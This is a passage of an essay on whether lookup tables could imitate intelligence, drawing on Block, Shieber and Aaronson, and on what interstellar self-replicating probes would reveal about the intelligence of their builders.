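Block estimated that his machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings for an hour's conversation, but replied that its size doesn't matter to a claim about what intelligence is. Even a machine that could exist only under different laws of physics would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly.

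Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, asked what follows if we do care about the laws of physics. In a conversation that carries β bits of information a second, a table with S bits of storage can last for at most

t = log₂(S) / β

seconds. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes β to be about 17, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word. He then supposes that a machine can store one bit in the smallest volume that has any meaning in current physics, which is far more generous than any real technology.

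| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| A sphere with a radius of about seven billion light years | 37 seconds |
| The largest sphere whose parts can send answers in time | 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter limit based on surface area | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Because of the logarithm, more storage barely helps. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds to the longest of these conversations.

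*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) conceded that Block was right in principle and proposed a slightly stricter definition: an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No lookup table that could physically exist could keep up a conversation for a minute, so a machine that passes a long test must be using a more compact method. The paper also showed how a sample of tests can reveal a general ability. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible cases, the chance that it handles over three-quarters of 100 random ones is less than 1 in 500. By the same calculation, if a self-replicating probe succeeded in 80 of 100 randomly chosen planetary systems, we could be fairly sure that it would work in most of the others.

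In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson used the size of the table in a different argument. He observed that people decide whether someone is conscious after exchanging some amount of information, certainly less than 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could imitate any person throughout such an exchange, so a sceptic has to argue that a computer would need too much time or memory to pass the test, not that passing is impossible. Aaronson also cited an estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. At one bit per entry, the probe's table would reach that limit after about 404 steps.

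Some philosophers go further and argue that a compact program would need concepts, learning and reasoning to pass the test, because nothing else could explain how it managed with so little memory. Aaronson found this very interesting but was reluctant to conclude that a compact program would be conscious while a table with the same behaviour would not. Block also objected that a computer simulating every particle in a person's body could respond as that person would, without a table that grows exponentially, and arguably wouldn't be intelligent either.

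### Where a short table is enough

The calculation assumes that every observation is unpredictable and that every history needs its own entry, which isn't true in many environments. If only one result is possible at each step, 400 steps need 400 entries. If 20 of the 400 observations are unpredictable and the rest are certain, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and a table for the whole mission needs at most about 400 million entries. If the right action depends only on the last ten observations, 1,024 entries are enough for a mission of any length.

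A complex environment isn't necessarily hard to deal with. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing does as well as any other. Similarly, correctly oriented reflectors in McInnes's model of a dense Dyson bubble don't have to act to correct their drift. The shade they cast on one another makes stray reflectors move back towards their places, whereas a lone reflector would keep drifting.

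Parts of an interstellar mission are predictable enough for short tables of responses. A probe coasting through empty space needs little control, and its makers can calculate most of its course in advance. Mining an unknown asteroid is much less predictable, because the metal may be in a different form or a drill may break in a way nobody listed. The size argument therefore supports a limited version of the necessity claim. A controller has to work out its responses on the spot when it faces many surprises that each need a different one, because no stored list could cover them all. But a compact method is enough for this, and it can be simple. Termites, with tiny brains and a few inherited responses, repair damage to their mounds that they have never met before.

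### Who did the work?

A lookup table moves the work of deciding from the moment of action to when someone fills in the table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this as a trade in which enough memory reduces the computing to a minimum. For Block's machine, the trade is terrible. A live controller makes 400 decisions on a 400-step mission, but the table's maker has to make one for every possible history, or about 10¹¹⁸ times as many. Even if each decision required erasing only one bit at room temperature, the work would take the Sun's full output for about 10⁶⁶ years.

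Making a short lookup table may take less work than the table saves. Engineers can work out a 1,024-entry table once and copy it into a million probes, none of which then has to work out the answers itself. Such a fleet would not be evidence that intelligence is unnecessary for starflight, because the engineers supplied the intelligence beforehand.

No thinking is needed if blind trial can fill the table. Suppose each entry offers two possible actions, only one of them right. Random guessing fills 20 entries correctly about once in a million attempts, and microbes can easily make that many attempts, as perhaps could a very large fleet. For 1,024 entries the odds are about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But if each correct entry brings some benefit by itself, trying both actions for every entry takes only 2,048 trials, and natural selection can keep the better action each time. The first working starship seems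 to offer very few of these partial benefits.

A strategy that is simple to follow can be very hard to find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for imitating people might exist even if finding it took an exponential amount of work. Replicating probes might likewise run on a short, simple program that only a superintelligence, or a very long search, could have discovered. In that case, we could infer almost nothing about how much thinking went into a probe from how little it computes.

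### If the sufficiency claim failed

What a failure would show about intelligence depends on its cause. If physics ruled out the feat, we would learn nothing about minds. If superintelligent civilisations could build starships but preferred a quiet life, as in Corbet's mundane universe, we would learn that great thinking ability doesn't necessarily bring large goals, which would support Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any aim. It would also mean that Levin's measure and Legg and Hutter's could give the same mind opposite rankings.

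If a superintelligence failed to build starships or megastructures because it lacked ores, energy or factories, that would support Vinding's distinction between thinking and achieving goals. The limits would lie in the surrounding economy, and greater intelligence would help only if it led to a way around the shortage.

The most surprising case would be a civilisation with every resource and a strong wish to succeed that searched for a million years without finding a working replicator, although one was physically possible. Chollet's discussion of the No Free Lunch theorem suggests how this could happen. The theorem holds that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. Clever methods do better in practice because real problems contain patterns they can exploit. A combination lock that gives no clues has no such patterns, so a genius can open it no faster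 than anyone else who tries the numbers at the same speed. If designing a replicator were like opening that lock, intelligence would be less of an all-purpose power than forecasters assume. But such a failure seems unlikely, because engineers have so far found plenty of patterns in chemistry, mining and manufacturing.

### If the necessity claim failed

If a civilisation with human-level intelligence reached the stars after a very long effort, human-level thinking would be enough for starflight. Greater intelligence would save time and reduce the number of failed probes, but starflight would be possible without it. This would fit Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers, though one success couldn't prove that people can understand everything.

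Chess illustrates how the best humans could be close to a ceiling. Vinding notes that the highest human rating ever was 2,882 and that estimates for the best possible player are around 3,600. An early beginner rates about 300, so the best human has covered nearly four-fifths of the distance from a beginner to perfect play. The remaining gap still decides games, because a player that far behind would be expected to score only about 1.5%. But mining an asteroid involves no opponent, so a civilisation only needs a design that works, unless it is racing a rival. Vinding admits that chess is too limited to settle the matter, and engineering may have far more room above the human level.

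Legg and Hutter suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. If a replicator that nobody designed had spread between the stars, starflight might by that standard be an easy problem that only looks hard to us. Reaching another star would then be no better a test of intelligence than having many descendants.

Either kind of failure would also change what we could infer about the builders of an alien probe. Suppose that 10 civilisations in every 1,000 are superintelligent, that 90% of these launch probes, and that every civilisation that launches probes sends the same number. If 10% of the other 990 also launch them, there are 9 superintelligent launchers and 99 ordinary ones, so a probe found at random has only about an 8% chance of coming from a superintelligence. If only one ordinary civilisation in a thousand launches probes, the chance rises to about 90%,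 and it reaches 100% only if the necessity claim is true.
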